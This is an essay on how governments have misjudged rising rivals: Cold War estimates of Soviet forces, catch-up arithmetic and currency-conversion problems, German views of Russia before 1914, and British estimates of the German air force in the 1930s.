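# Misjudging a rival's rise: intelligence errors about growing powers, from the bomber gap to AI

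## How a rival's growth is estimated from outside

Governments set defence budgets, choose allies and sometimes go to war because of what they believe about a rival's growth. The rival usually publishes little about its forces and may have reason to mislead, so intelligence agencies, military staffs and economists work from partial evidence, and they have both overestimated and underestimated rivals. American agencies overestimated the Soviet bomber and missile forces of the 1950s, then underestimated the missile build-up of the 1960s. In the 1980s many Western writers expected Japan to dominate the world economy. Similar estimates of China's output, military spending and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI) now inform American policy towards the country.

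All of these are judgments about a power shift, a change in the relative strength of two states over time. Each combines an estimate of the rival's current strength with a forecast of its future strength, and either can be wrong on its own.

### Present strength, forecasts and intentions

There is no agreed measure even of a country's present strength. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, cites one common index in its explainer *Grand Strategy* (2024). The index combines military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century* (2016), Brooks and Wohlforth argue that such indexes left out the growing importance of technology in the later Cold War, and so did not capture changes that were undermining Soviet power. For military strength alone, the Stockholm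 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes two traditional methods. Analysts either count soldiers, tanks and aircraft, or convert the rival's military budget into dollars.

An analyst can check a count of today's missiles against a photograph. A forecast also depends on decisions the rival has not yet made, so it can fail even when every fact in it is correct. This is one reason American estimates of Soviet forces normally covered only the next five years.

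In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the former CIA estimator Raymond Garthoff describes two parallel series of American papers between 1946 and 1952, one on whether Soviet leaders meant to start a war and the other on what Soviet forces could do if they did. The capability papers usually placed the danger a year and a half to two years away, and it stayed that far away as time passed. Virtually all of the collection and analysis still went to capabilities, presumably because forces could be counted.

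The word "capability" was also ambiguous. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, complained that his colleagues used it to mean a feasible course of action, a raw strength or a talent, without saying which.

### Filling gaps in the evidence

In the essays collected as *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), Kent wrote, "Estimating is what you do when you do not know." He pictured a good estimate as a pyramid, with facts forming the base and deduction forming the sides. Where the evidence runs out, the analyst can extrapolate to a sharp point or leave the top off and give a range. Kent also described a dishonest method, in which the analyst picks the conclusion first and builds down from it to the facts.

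Between the base and the point, analysts have three usual ways to proceed.

**Extrapolating a trend** means extending a line through past observations. This works while the rival stays on the same course, but it misses turning points. According to Garthoff, American estimates of Soviet military manpower stayed between 4 and 4.5 million through the early and middle 1950s. The real figure had climbed from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, and it fell back to around 4 million by the late 1950s. With a new weapon, analysts may have very few observations to extend. American analysts projected a Soviet bomber fleet partly from the aircraft they saw at a Soviet air display in 1955.

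**Inferring output from capacity.** Analysts who can see a factory can estimate the most it could produce. To estimate its actual output, they have to assume how many shifts it works, how quickly its workers learn and how much of its floor space goes to the weapon in question.

Analysts estimated the size of the Soviet army in the same way, counting divisions instead of factories. The US Army's count of about 175 Soviet line divisions was probably sound, but analysts had little evidence of how many men the divisions outside East Germany held. They assumed an average of 70 per cent of full strength, and later work put the average at about half that. In January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared a total force of 3,624,000, while the American estimate at the time was 4,325,000. The CIA pressed the American armed services to justify their figures in detail. In many cases they could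 not, and the agencies eventually accepted Khrushchev's number as "substantially correct".

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival will do what one would do oneself. American planners cared most about intercontinental war, so they expected the Soviet Union to build a large fleet of tankers to refuel its bombers in flight. In 1954 they forecast 850 tankers by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience of aerial refuelling. It acquired about 70. Mirror-imaging also led them to underestimate weapons aimed at Europe and Asia. In early 1960 the intelligence agencies put the Soviet requirement for medium- and intermediate-range missiles at 250 launchers, but the force eventually reached 709. As Garthoff points out, these theatres seemed peripheral to the Americans, but Soviet leaders had NATO's nuclear forces close to their borders. Because the same assumption made some estimates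 too high and others too low, reducing them all by the same proportion would not have corrected them.

Each method can yield a single number that looks more certain than the evidence justifies. Officials seem prone to overconfidence in general. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that 96 per cent would have performed better had they made every judgment with less certainty.

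### National Intelligence Estimates and the worst case

Many of the Cold War numbers in this history come from National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). An NIE is a formal joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies, in which an agency may record its dissent. General Walter Bedell Smith introduced the series in 1950, when he took over as Director of Central Intelligence after the CIA had failed to foresee the Korean War.

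*The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) describes the modern procedure for producing an estimate. The council, a body of senior analysts, settles the terms of reference and assigns people to write a draft. Representatives of the intelligence agencies then go through the draft line by line, and the agency heads review it before it goes to the president and Congress. This normally takes several months and can take more than a year.

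Sherman Kent explained that a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence. The other intelligence chiefs could not outvote him, but any who disagreed could state their own view in a footnote. The Director of National Intelligence now has this authority over the estimates.

Footnotes let a reader see where the agencies differ, and some of the Cold War dissents turned out to be closer to the truth than the main text. But there is pressure to keep them few. According to an internal CIA paper, an estimate full of large disagreements does a policymaker little or no good. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo for members of Congress, lists the dangers of too little disagreement, including groupthink and compromise wording that commits nobody to anything. It also reports a Senate committee's finding that analysts working on the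 mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons had built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying the earlier uncertainty forward. Long-range forecasts of a rival's growth are especially prone to this error, since each year's figure rests on the one before.

Cold War agencies also had a reason to estimate high. Garthoff writes that analysts often hedged towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying more defence than necessary. A worst-case estimate describes the most a rival could do rather than what it will most likely do. Policymakers were supposed to choose whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most serious one, but nobody put the choice to them directly, so analysts sometimes made it themselves.

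Overestimates made out of caution compound, even when each would look prudent on its own. An analyst who overestimates the number of factories, the output per factory, and the share of output going to one weapon by 50 percent each will finish with a figure more than three times too large.

Kent also described analysts with less respectable motives, who saw where their reasoning was leading and backed away because the conclusion would hurt their department's budget or make them seem soft on communism.

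Garthoff's more basic objection is that the analysts treated the threat as fixed and rarely considered that Soviet programmes might partly be a response to American ones. If they were, building American forces against an exaggerated threat could waste money and also prompt the Soviet Union to build more.

### Growth rates and the overtaking date

Forecasts about whole economies often come down to an overtaking date, the year in which the rival's economy passes the leader's. Let L and R be the present sizes of leader and rival, and gL and gR their annual growth rates. After T years the leader's economy will be L(1 + gL)^T and the rival's R(1 + gR)^T. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives:

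T = ln(L/R) / ln((1 + gR)/(1 + gL))

The formula applies only to a smaller rival that grows faster than the leader. For a leader growing at 3 per cent a year, the table gives the approximate number of years until a rival catches up if it starts at half the leader's size or at 40 per cent.

| Rival's annual growth | Starting at 50% of the leader | Starting at 40% of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 24 years | 32 years |
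| 5% | 36 years | 48 years |
| 4% | 72 years | 95 years |

The catch-up time depends on the difference between the two growth rates, and when that difference is small, a small error in it has a large effect. For a rival at half the leader's size, lowering its growth from 6 to 5 per cent adds 12 years to the catch-up time, and lowering it from 5 to 4 adds another 36. Few forecasters can predict a country's growth over several decades to within one percentage point. The formula also holds both rates constant, so using a growth rate from a boom assumes that the boom will last for the whole period.

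### Comparing two countries in one currency

The starting ratio, L/R, is also uncertain because the two countries measure output in different currencies. The simplest conversion uses the market exchange rate, but many things a country buys are never traded across borders. Writers in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, point out that travellers find a dollar buys more food, clothing or housing in a poorer country than in a richer one. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this difference by using a conversion rate at which the same basket of goods costs the same in both countries.

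The two countries are hard to compare because they buy different mixes of soldiers and weapons. For example, a home country might have 5 soldiers and 5 missiles, while its rival has 10 soldiers and 1 missile. At home, a soldier and a missile each cost 100. In the rival's currency, a soldier costs 10 and a missile costs 100.

| | Cost at home prices | Cost at the rival's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Home force (5 soldiers, 5 missiles) | 1,000 | 550 |
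| Rival force (10 soldiers, 1 missile) | 1,100 | 200 |
| Rival as a share of home | 110% | 36% |

The rival is slightly ahead at home prices and far behind at its own, and both calculations are correct. Home prices put a high value on soldiers, which the rival has in abundance because they cost it little. The ratio between two economies or forces depends on whose prices one uses, which economists call the index-number problem. The CIA faced it when it compared Soviet and American output in roubles and in dollars. A common compromise is the geometric mean of the two ratios, here 63 per cent, known as a Fisher index. It treats the two countries alike, but it is still a convention and does not show which army would win.

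The market exchange rate can give yet another answer. If the two countries trade only missiles, their currencies should exchange at about one for one, since a missile costs 100 in each currency. At that rate, the rival's budget of 200 is 20 per cent of the home budget of 1,000.

For comparing military budgets in real terms, VoxEU's *Why Military Purchasing Power Parity Matters* rejects both the market exchange rate and the ordinary PPP rate, which reflects prices across the whole economy. The right rate would compare the unit cost of defence itself, but nobody can observe the price of a unit of defence. Another VoxEU column, *Mismeasuring China's Military Spending*, works around this by splitting the budget into personnel, equipment and operations. It uses the market rate for equipment, arguing that most equipment or a close substitute is tradable, and combines the parts with a Fisher index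 or a similar index. Anyone using such a method still has to decide how many of one country's soldiers equal one of the other's, given differences in training and equipment.

The choice of exchange rate can affect estimates of a rival's military spending more than secrecy does. In a University of Western Australia discussion paper, Robertson cites a US Defense Department study whose dollar estimates of China's military budget differed by more than 200 per cent depending on the rate used. He compares this with errors of around 50 per cent from misreporting and misclassification.

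### Tracing an error's effect on policy

It is much easier to show that an estimate was wrong than to show that the error changed anything. To show that it did, a historian has to judge what the government would have done with a correct estimate.

Some large errors seem to have had little effect. In the 1950s American agencies overestimated the growth of the Soviet submarine force, all-weather fighters and even an aircraft carrier force, but Garthoff judges that none of these mistakes had an important influence on national policy. Intelligence was only one of what Kent called "a score of forces at work" on a decision, alongside budgets, lobbies and public opinion. Ford likewise holds in *Estimative Intelligence* that US policy does not rest directly on national estimates, whose influence varies from case to case.

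Policymakers also choose the intelligence that suits them. NSC 68, the April 1950 paper that set out American Cold War strategy, used an agreed forecast of the number of Soviet atomic bombs but ignored the CIA's view that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The political scientist Richard Betts argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that leaders often dismiss correct estimates. If he is right, a better estimate would sometimes have made no difference.

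Responses to an estimate can also change the facts it described. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if a warning of attack leads the attacker to call off the plan, the prediction turns out false and the analysts look foolish. A forecast of a rival's build-up has the same problem, because a strong response might discourage the rival or spur it on.

Historians can still narrow the question by checking whether officials cited the estimate when they asked for money, whether they had wanted the same programme before the estimate appeared, and what happened to the programme after the agencies corrected the estimate. If it kept growing after the agencies withdrew the figure that justified it, the error probably did not sustain it, though Congress may have first voted for it because of the error.

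## Perceived and material power: Russia before 1914

Scholars of international relations disagree about what states respond to, and whether a misjudgment changes policy depends partly on the answer. Some hold that states respond to material power, a state's resources such as output, forces and technology, whatever others believe about them. Others hold that states respond to perceived power, what decision-makers believe about those resources and where they are heading. On the first view, a government that misjudges a rival will soon correct itself, and the error will delay its policy more than redirect it. On the second, a large error can lead to an arms race or a war that the resources alone would not have caused.

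William Wohlforth's *The Perception of Power* (1987), a study of how European governments rated Russia before the First World War, made an early and influential case for the second view. Wohlforth, an American political scientist, began with the problem that more than twenty years of statistical research in his field had not settled whether equal power between states makes war more or less likely. That research counted resources, but the officials who chose war or peace had acted on their own impressions, so he studied what attachés, ambassadors and general staffs wrote at the time.

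### After the defeat of 1905

Japan defeated Russia on land and at sea in 1904–05, and a revolution nearly brought down the tsar. Until then German internal reports had stressed Russia's strength. Afterwards German leaders uniformly dismissed it, according to *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, a study by Tessman, Peltier and Higgins of German perceptions of power from 1871 to 1914. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who became foreign secretary in 1910, thought the Russians themselves knew they stood no chance in a war with Germany.

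German leaders relied on this low opinion in the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia over Russian and Serbian protests. *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (2021), a passage of Wohlforth's article reprinted by Roads to the Great War, reports that officials in Berlin believed no rational Russian would risk war while the army was unprepared and the country weak at home. They were right, and Russia gave way in March 1909. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, saw this as a missed chance. He wrote to his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, that such favourable conditions for a war were unlikely to return.

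German opinion had barely changed by 1912, when the First Balkan War raised the possibility of fighting between Russia and Austria-Hungary. The German embassy in St Petersburg, the foreign minister, the chancellor, the war minister, the general staff and the kaiser all thought Russia too weak to act. Some of the evidence was poor. In October 1913 Kaiser Wilhelm II told the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, that he need not worry about Russia for the next six years. His source was a Baltic German acquaintance, who had repeated a remark the tsar made after a war council that March.

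Other governments also rated Russia low, though not always as low as the Germans did. In 1908 the British military attaché in St Petersburg reported that his German colleague held an "exceedingly unfavorable opinion" of the Russian army. Henry Wilson, director of military operations at the War Office from 1910, was also dismissive of the Russians. In staff talks in August 1911, the Russian chief of staff warned the French that his army could not fight Germany with any certainty of success for at least two years, although French strategy depended on an early Russian attack in the east.

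Some Austrians went further than the Germans. Wohlforth quotes General Moritz von Auffenberg's view that Austria-Hungary had good chances even in a war against Russia alone. His estimate was the most plainly wrong of them all, as Russian armies drove the Austro-Hungarians out of most of Galicia within weeks of the start of the war in 1914.

### Rearmament and the forecast for 1917

Opinion about Russia's future changed much faster than opinion about its present. Russian finances looked strong, the economy was growing, and French loans were paying for railways to carry troops west. The government also adopted a four-year rearmament plan, the "Great Programme", which would add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917. The plan was partly a response to Germany's 1913 army law, the kind of reaction Garthoff later accused American analysts of ignoring.

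According to Roads to the Great War, most German officials still looked down on the Russian army as it stood in 1914. But in May of that year Moltke told Conrad that waiting would only lessen their chances, because Germany could not compete with Russia in numbers. That month he also told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that he did not know how Germany would deal with its enemies then. Germany was still more or less a match for them, he said, so its policy should aim at an early war.

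Moltke's beliefs that Russia was still weak and that it would become strong were more dangerous together than either would have been alone. Russia's expected rise gave him a reason to hurry, and its perceived weakness removed a good reason to avoid a war.

Britain and France saw the same growth. In the spring of 1914 the British ambassador in St Petersburg, George Buchanan, warned London that Russia was becoming so powerful that Britain had to keep its friendship, almost whatever that required. RUSI (1914), the British defence institute, dates the translated article *The Russian Army in a Future War* to 1 July, when Russian military power seemed to be rising. In 1914 the French economist Edmond Théry published a study of the Russian economy. He wrote that Russia would dominate Europe politically, economically and financially if the trends of 1900–1912 continued until 1950, a forecast that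 extrapolated 12 years of data over another 38.

Russian officials were less confident about the near future. Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the war minister, later told a foreign ministry official that Russia would have remained inferior to Germany and Austria-Hungary until 1917 or even 1918, despite French support. His date is close to Moltke's. German intelligence does not seem to have been wrong about this, perhaps because the Russian programme had a public completion date.

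### What the material indicators showed

Simple counts of resources give conflicting pictures of Russia in 1913. In Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), Russia has about 175 million people to Germany's 67 million, but it makes less than 5 million tons of steel to Germany's 17.6 million. An analyst has to decide how much weight to give each. The common six-part index that Defense Priorities cites, from the Correlates of War research project, favours a country with many people and a large army, and it has no term for the quality of officers, railways or administration.

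One study that used these indicators concluded that the great powers were in balance in 1905 and that the balance had tipped towards Russia, France and Britain by 1910. But Wohlforth found in the documents that officials at the time thought the balance was most disturbed in 1905, just after Russia's defeat, and was only beginning to recover in 1910.

He then worked out how much the difference mattered for the statistical research on war. J. David Singer and his colleagues, who built the Correlates of War data, measured how concentrated power was among the major states. If each of N states holds a share s of their combined power, the index is:

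CON = √[(Σs² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

The concentration index equals 0 when all the states have equal capabilities and 1 when one state has them all. Singer's group found that equality was associated with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. This widely discussed result depended heavily on three very large wars, the two world wars and the Korean War, which all fell in periods of low concentration.

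In the data for the First World War, Russia had 18 per cent of the major powers' strength. Wohlforth reduced this to 10 per cent and added the difference to Germany's share, as the contemporary reports suggested. This raised the index from 0.208, close to its lowest value, to 0.244, near its average of 0.250. He added that the twentieth-century finding would disappear entirely if the figures for the Second World War were similarly mistaken.

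Wohlforth conceded that assigning such percentages is somewhat arbitrary. No one in Berlin recorded an estimate that Russia held 10 per cent of total power. His recalculation therefore does little to establish how powerful Russia actually was, but it shows how much a famous result depended on one doubtful number.

Tessman and colleagues use a formal model to try to reconcile the indicators with the documents. They transform the usual capability scores using findings from psychology. People anchor on a first estimate and adjust it too little, so leaders in the model revise their view of a rival slowly until a war or another severe crisis forces them to start again. They also revise their view of their own country more often than their view of others, and accept good news about it faster than bad. Tessman and colleagues report that the transformed scores fit German diplomatic documents better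 than the raw ones, especially on the anxiety about Russia's recovery. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that assumes defeat resets a country's reputation will naturally show Russia's reputation falling after 1905.

### The decisions of July 1914

Both German beliefs about Russia appear in the records of July 1914, after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. On 5 July the kaiser promised the Austro-Hungarian ambassador his support against Serbia and told him that Russia was in no way ready for war and would think twice before fighting. The next day the ambassador reported that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, considered the present moment more favourable than a later one. On 18 July Jagow wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany with its numbers, its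 Baltic fleet and its strategic railways.

Historians disagree about how much this reasoning drove the decision. Fritz Fischer, the German historian whose books of the 1960s opened the modern controversy, saw a leadership that wanted war and had been preparing for it. Tessman and colleagues interpret their evidence as supporting the view that the war was preventive, fought because Germany's chance of beating Russia was shrinking. On another reading, Bethmann Hollweg gambled that Austria-Hungary could defeat Serbia while an unready Russia stayed out, and he accepted a general war if the gamble failed. In that case, the judgment that Russia was weak in 1914 mattered most, and the forecast for 1917 only made the risk easier to bear.

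Jagow's letter can support either side. He wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not run away if the fight came.

Moltke's record is a further reason for caution, because he wanted war even when Berlin thought Russia weak. He regretted the lost opportunity in 1909, and in 1912 he called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". Both statements came before the Great Programme, so the later estimate of a stronger Russia cannot have been his only reason for wanting war. Germany had also let better chances pass in 1905 and 1909, when its leaders were even surer of winning. We therefore cannot explain the war by fear of a stronger Russia unless we also explain why the civilians agreed to it in 1914.

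Another objection is that Russia's growth was real. If Germany went to war because Russia was in fact overtaking it, the case supports the view that material power determines how states act. Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that German leaders acted on a largely accurate view of their country's long-term decline. Nobody can check the German forecast of Russia's strength, because the war and the revolution of 1917 destroyed the army and the state it described.

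Germany's clearer errors concerned 1914. The Schlieffen-Moltke plan counted on slow Russian mobilisation to give Germany about six weeks to defeat France, but Russian troops were in East Prussia by mid-August. The kaiser also wrongly expected Russia to hesitate. Russian ministers knew when they met on 24 July that their rearmament was unfinished, but they decided to stand firm, largely because they thought that giving way again, as in 1909, would bring further demands. A better estimate of Russian mobilisation and resolve might have made Berlin more careful, though Moltke would probably still have argued for war sooner rather than later.

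### Whether errors wash out

Structural realists explain international politics by the distribution of power among states, and their theory does not require leaders to judge that power correctly. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the school, argued that states which misread their position lose wars, territory or influence, and that other states learn from their example. In the long run, behaviour should therefore follow material power, whatever any one cabinet believes. In a passage quoted in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (Rose 1998), Waltz said that his theory describes the pressures on states and the range of likely outcomes, but not exactly how a particular state will respond.

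Gideon Rose's review covered five books, including Wohlforth's, and gave the name "neoclassical realism" to the approach he found in them. Its adherents agree that relative material power comes first and sets the limits of a country's foreign policy. They deny that it passes smoothly into decisions, and Rose gives three reasons:

- Leaders act on their perceptions of power, which may not follow material trends closely over the short to medium term.
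- Leaders cannot always draw on all of a country's resources, so two countries of similar size may act differently if one state is better at taxing and conscripting.
- Pressure from outside often narrows the choices without settling which one a government makes.

The tsar's government ruled an enormous population but could arm and transport only part of it, so the German officials who discounted Russia's size had some reason to do so.

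Much of the disagreement is about the length of time in question. Rose allows that the influence of the international system is easier to see over long periods than short ones, and a structural realist could accept nearly all of his account of a single decade. But a war can start before leaders correct a misjudgment. If German leaders misjudged Russia in the summer of 1914, a correction by 1920 would have come too late to affect their decisions that summer.

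Perception can also be used to explain almost any war, because a scholar who already knows that a government went to war can usually find an official who felt threatened. Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik made a related criticism in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), which argues that realists who bring in perceptions and domestic politics give up what made their theory distinctive. The best way to guard against hindsight is to establish what officials believed from documents written before the decision, as Wohlforth tried to do for Russia.

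Wohlforth extended the argument to the Cold War in *The Elusive Balance* (1993). He argued that if power shapes international politics, it does so mostly through the perceptions of the people who make decisions for states. After 1945, American and Soviet leaders disagreed about which resources counted and which way the balance of power was moving. Neither side could prove its view without a war, so they tested their views in crises. He also explained the end of the Cold War by a change in how Soviet leaders saw their country's decline.

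### How British officials judged their own decline

Aaron Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* (1988), a study of Britain between 1895 and 1905, describes a government with no single, orderly view of its position, though the general term "perception" can suggest one. Friedberg complained, in a sentence that Tessman and colleagues quote, that scholars usually overlook "the intervening mechanisms of perception, analysis, and decision". He looked for those mechanisms in the British departments responsible for trade, finance, the navy and the army.

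He found that each used its own indicator. In the argument over trade, Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, pointed to disappointing exports of manufactured goods, and his free-trade opponents answered with figures for overall prosperity. The Treasury watched spending and taxation and feared that Britain was nearing the limit of what it could raise. The Admiralty counted battleships against the "two-power standard", which required the Royal Navy to equal the next two fleets combined. The army came to focus on how many men Britain would have to send to India if Russia attacked through Afghanistan, a number that grew as Russia built railways in Central Asia.

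Each indicator was simple enough to debate in cabinet but left out a good deal. Battleship totals, for instance, did not show whether Britain could afford to keep building. No office was responsible for combining the assessments, so ministers recognised decline at different times in different fields. The Admiralty had in effect conceded American waters to the United States by about 1901, while the cabinet was still divided over trade in 1903.

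These officials were judging their own country and had access to its accounts. Anyone estimating the strength of a foreign power has the same problem and less evidence. The kaiser's six years and Moltke's two or three implied different dates, though both estimates came from the same government within eight months of each other.

### Experiments on feeling powerful

Wohlforth and Friedberg studied how officials perceive power. More recently, researchers have studied how those perceptions affect the officials themselves. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy (2025) argues that leaders who feel strong are likely to see more threats. Realists generally assume that power brings security, which implies that leaders of strong states should see fewer. Pomeroy draws on psychological studies in which people who feel powerful pay less attention to others and rely more on gut feelings, stereotypes and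 existing beliefs, all of which tend to inflate threats.

In his main experiments, participants imagined leading a country whose neighbour was developing, or might be developing, nuclear weapons. Everyone read that there was a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour would eventually use such weapons against them. The strength of the participant's own country varied. A strike on the nuclear sites had a 90 per cent chance of success for those leading a much more powerful country and a 10 per cent chance for those leading an equal one. The American version added a much weaker country, with a 5 per cent chance.

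| Study | Participants | Estimated effect of power on perceived threat |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment in China, 2021 | 880 adults in Beijing | +0.25 on a ten-point scale (much stronger country compared with an equal one) |
| Experiment in the United States, 2024 | 1,434 adults | +0.24 on a seven-point scale of hostile intentions (much stronger compared with much weaker) |
| Survey of Russian elites, 2020 | 245 people interviewed in Moscow | Coefficients of 0.76 for the United States, 0.18 for NATO and 0.18 for Ukraine |

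All these effects were statistically significant, but those in the experiments were small, about a quarter of a point. Power had a larger effect on what the American participants wanted to do, raising their support for a preventive attack by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. In China, power had a stronger effect on people who already believed that other countries had aggressive intentions, which fits the idea that the powerful rely on prior beliefs.

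Other researchers had carried out the Russian survey, which covered officials, officers and legislators as well as people from business, the media and universities. Pomeroy combined three questions about Russia's influence and military strength into one measure. The coefficient for the United States comes from a yes-or-no question and means that the odds of calling the United States a threat roughly doubled with each one-unit rise in that measure. These are correlations, which could arise because people who accept the Kremlin's account of the world believe both that Russia is strong and that enemies surround it. Pomeroy controlled for membership of the ruling party, but that only partly captures acceptance of the Kremlin's account. In a further experiment he ran on Americans, those who read that US power had risen over the past ten years were more likely to agree that the country faced many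 threats than those who read that it had fallen.

For the Cold War, Pomeroy used 300 volumes of declassified American foreign policy papers from 1945 to 1988, containing over 142 million words. A computer model placed each word in a mathematical space according to the words that appear near it. He then measured whether terms for a Soviet, Chinese or Viet Cong threat lay closer to terms for American strength or to terms for American weakness. They lay closer to the strength terms in all three cases. When he adjusted for words such as "feel" and "instinct", which he used as a proxy for intuitive thinking, the association between strength and threat shrank.

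A strength of the text analysis is that it uses what real officials wrote in private. But papers about an enemy's forces ordinarily use words like "capability" and "power" and not "powerless", so some of the association may come from how officials write about defence rather than from what they felt.

Not all earlier experiments support Pomeroy's conclusions. He cites one in which participants with greater military strength perceived less threat, another in which the military balance had no effect on support for attacking, and a third with mixed results for rising and declining power.

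The participants in his experiments were in a very different position from a cabinet. They had no intelligence reports to weigh, no advisers to contradict them and nothing to lose. The scenario also gave the stronger country a far better chance of a successful strike, so greater support for attacking need not come from fear or intuition. One of his measures of intuitive thinking was whether participants thought it better to take risky military action now than to face possible losses later. Moltke told Jagow almost exactly that, and a general staff can reach the same view by counting divisions. Another measure, participants' confidence in their own threat assessments, came after the questions about threat, so it is weak evidence that intuition caused their answers.

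Pomeroy suggests that leaders of rising states may feel more fear than those of declining ones. Moltke doesn't fit this easily, because his alarm grew as he came to expect that Germany would lose ground to Russia. He still believed in May 1914, however, that Germany could win a war.

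## German air power, the Red Army and the Soviet atomic bomb, 1933–1949

Historians can now check the estimates that Britain, Germany and the United States made of their rivals between 1933 and 1949 against the rivals' own records, which they cannot do for Moltke's forecast of Russian strength. British officials first underestimated the growth of the German air force and later exaggerated what it could do. German officers greatly underestimated the Red Army before invading the Soviet Union in 1941. The first Soviet atomic bomb came almost four years earlier than the CIA expected.

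### British estimates of the German air force

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force, and until 1935 the Nazi government built one in secret. In November 1934 Winston Churchill, then a backbench critic of the government, warned that Germany was catching up. Stanley Baldwin, replying for the government, gave the House of Commons a low estimate of 600 German military aircraft of all kinds, which was about right, and a high estimate of 1,000. He put Britain's first-line strength, meaning aircraft in operational squadrons, at 880 and predicted that Britain would still have a lead of nearly 50 per cent in Europe a year later.

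In March 1935 Hitler told two visiting British ministers, John Simon and Anthony Eden, that his air force already equalled the squadrons based in Britain. This was false. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Germany had about 500 aircraft, of which 200 were operational first-line types. But the cabinet did not know this. In May Baldwin told the Commons that he had been completely wrong about Germany's future growth, and the government sped up the expansion of the Royal Air Force (RAF). Hitler's false claim led ministers towards a more accurate forecast, because Germany was about to overtake Britain.

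*The Ultimate Enemy*, by the Canadian historian Wesley Wark, is the main study of these estimates. Wark traces the early underestimates to the Air Ministry, whose officers considered the Germans thorough and expected them to train crews and build up reserves before adding squadrons. From about 1936 the estimates were too high instead. British airmen believed bombers could decide a war in its first weeks, and they assumed the Luftwaffe, the new German air force, was preparing a "knock-out blow" against London.

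The Luftwaffe had trained and equipped itself mainly to support the army. According to the historian Williamson Murray, it had about 2,900 aircraft in August 1938, of which only about 57 per cent were ready for operations. That September, General Hellmuth Felmy, who would have commanded an air campaign against Britain, reported that he lacked the means for a decisive one.

The size of the numerical error depends on which aircraft one counts. When war began in September 1939, the Air Ministry estimated that Germany had roughly 4,300 first-line aircraft. Weapons and Warfare gives a German total of 4,093, which would make the estimate nearly right. But only 2,893 were serviceable combat aircraft, so the estimate was almost 50 per cent too high as a measure of what could fight on the first day.

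The forecasts of bombing casualties were much less accurate. In 1937 planners expected an attack lasting 60 days, according to Richard Titmuss's *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), a volume of the British official history. They assumed 600 tons of bombs a day and 50 casualties per ton, which gave 1.8 million casualties, a third of them dead. They based the figure of 50 on a few raids on London in 1917 and 1918. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, a tenth of the deaths forecast for the first two months.

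### The effect on Munich and on air defence

In September 1938 Hitler threatened to invade Czechoslovakia unless it gave up the Sudetenland, its largely German-speaking border region. Britain and France agreed to the transfer at Munich. Wark argues that worst-case estimates of German strength made the British government readier to concede. On 24 September, during the crisis, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had flown home over London and imagined a German bomber taking the same course. A few days earlier General Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, had advised that Britain would do better to fight in six to twelve months, when its air defences would be stronger.

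The fear extended beyond Whitehall. *The German Air Force* (1939), an article in *Aircraft Engineering*, noted that statements about German air superiority had helped shape opinion at the time of Munich. Wild claims spread easily because Germany treated disclosing information about its air force as a form of treason.

It is harder to show that a correct estimate would have changed the decision. Chamberlain also sought a settlement with Hitler because he thought that another war would be a catastrophe and that Britain could not easily afford one, and because the Dominions did not want to fight for Czechoslovakia. The chiefs of staff had advised in March that Britain and France could not stop Germany from overrunning the country. Even with a correct count of German bombers, the RAF would still have had only about five squadrons of modern Hurricanes at the time of the crisis.

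Wark's account of 1939 strengthens his argument. Germany had grown stronger since Munich, but British assessments became more confident that winter and spring, and the government guaranteed Poland's independence in March. British policy in those months followed perceived power more closely than material power, though Hitler's occupation of Prague in March had also convinced many people that concessions would not satisfy him.

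The same fear of bombing helped Britain prepare. In December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, recommended moving money from bombers to fighters. He argued that the RAF's first task was to prevent a knock-out blow. The Treasury also wanted savings, and fighters were cheaper than bombers. By the outbreak of war Britain had a chain of radar stations along its coast and a growing force of Hurricanes and Spitfires. It needed them in 1940, when Germany held airfields in France and the Low Countries and the air threat was much closer to what planners had feared in 1938.

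### German estimates of the Soviet Union

German planning for an invasion of the Soviet Union began in July 1940, just after the defeat of France. The US Department of the Army's *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955), a study based on captured records, reports that in the first discussions planners assumed the Soviets had 50 to 75 good divisions in Europe. By June 1941 German intelligence estimated that the whole Red Army had about 170 infantry and 33 cavalry divisions, plus 46 motorised and armoured brigades.

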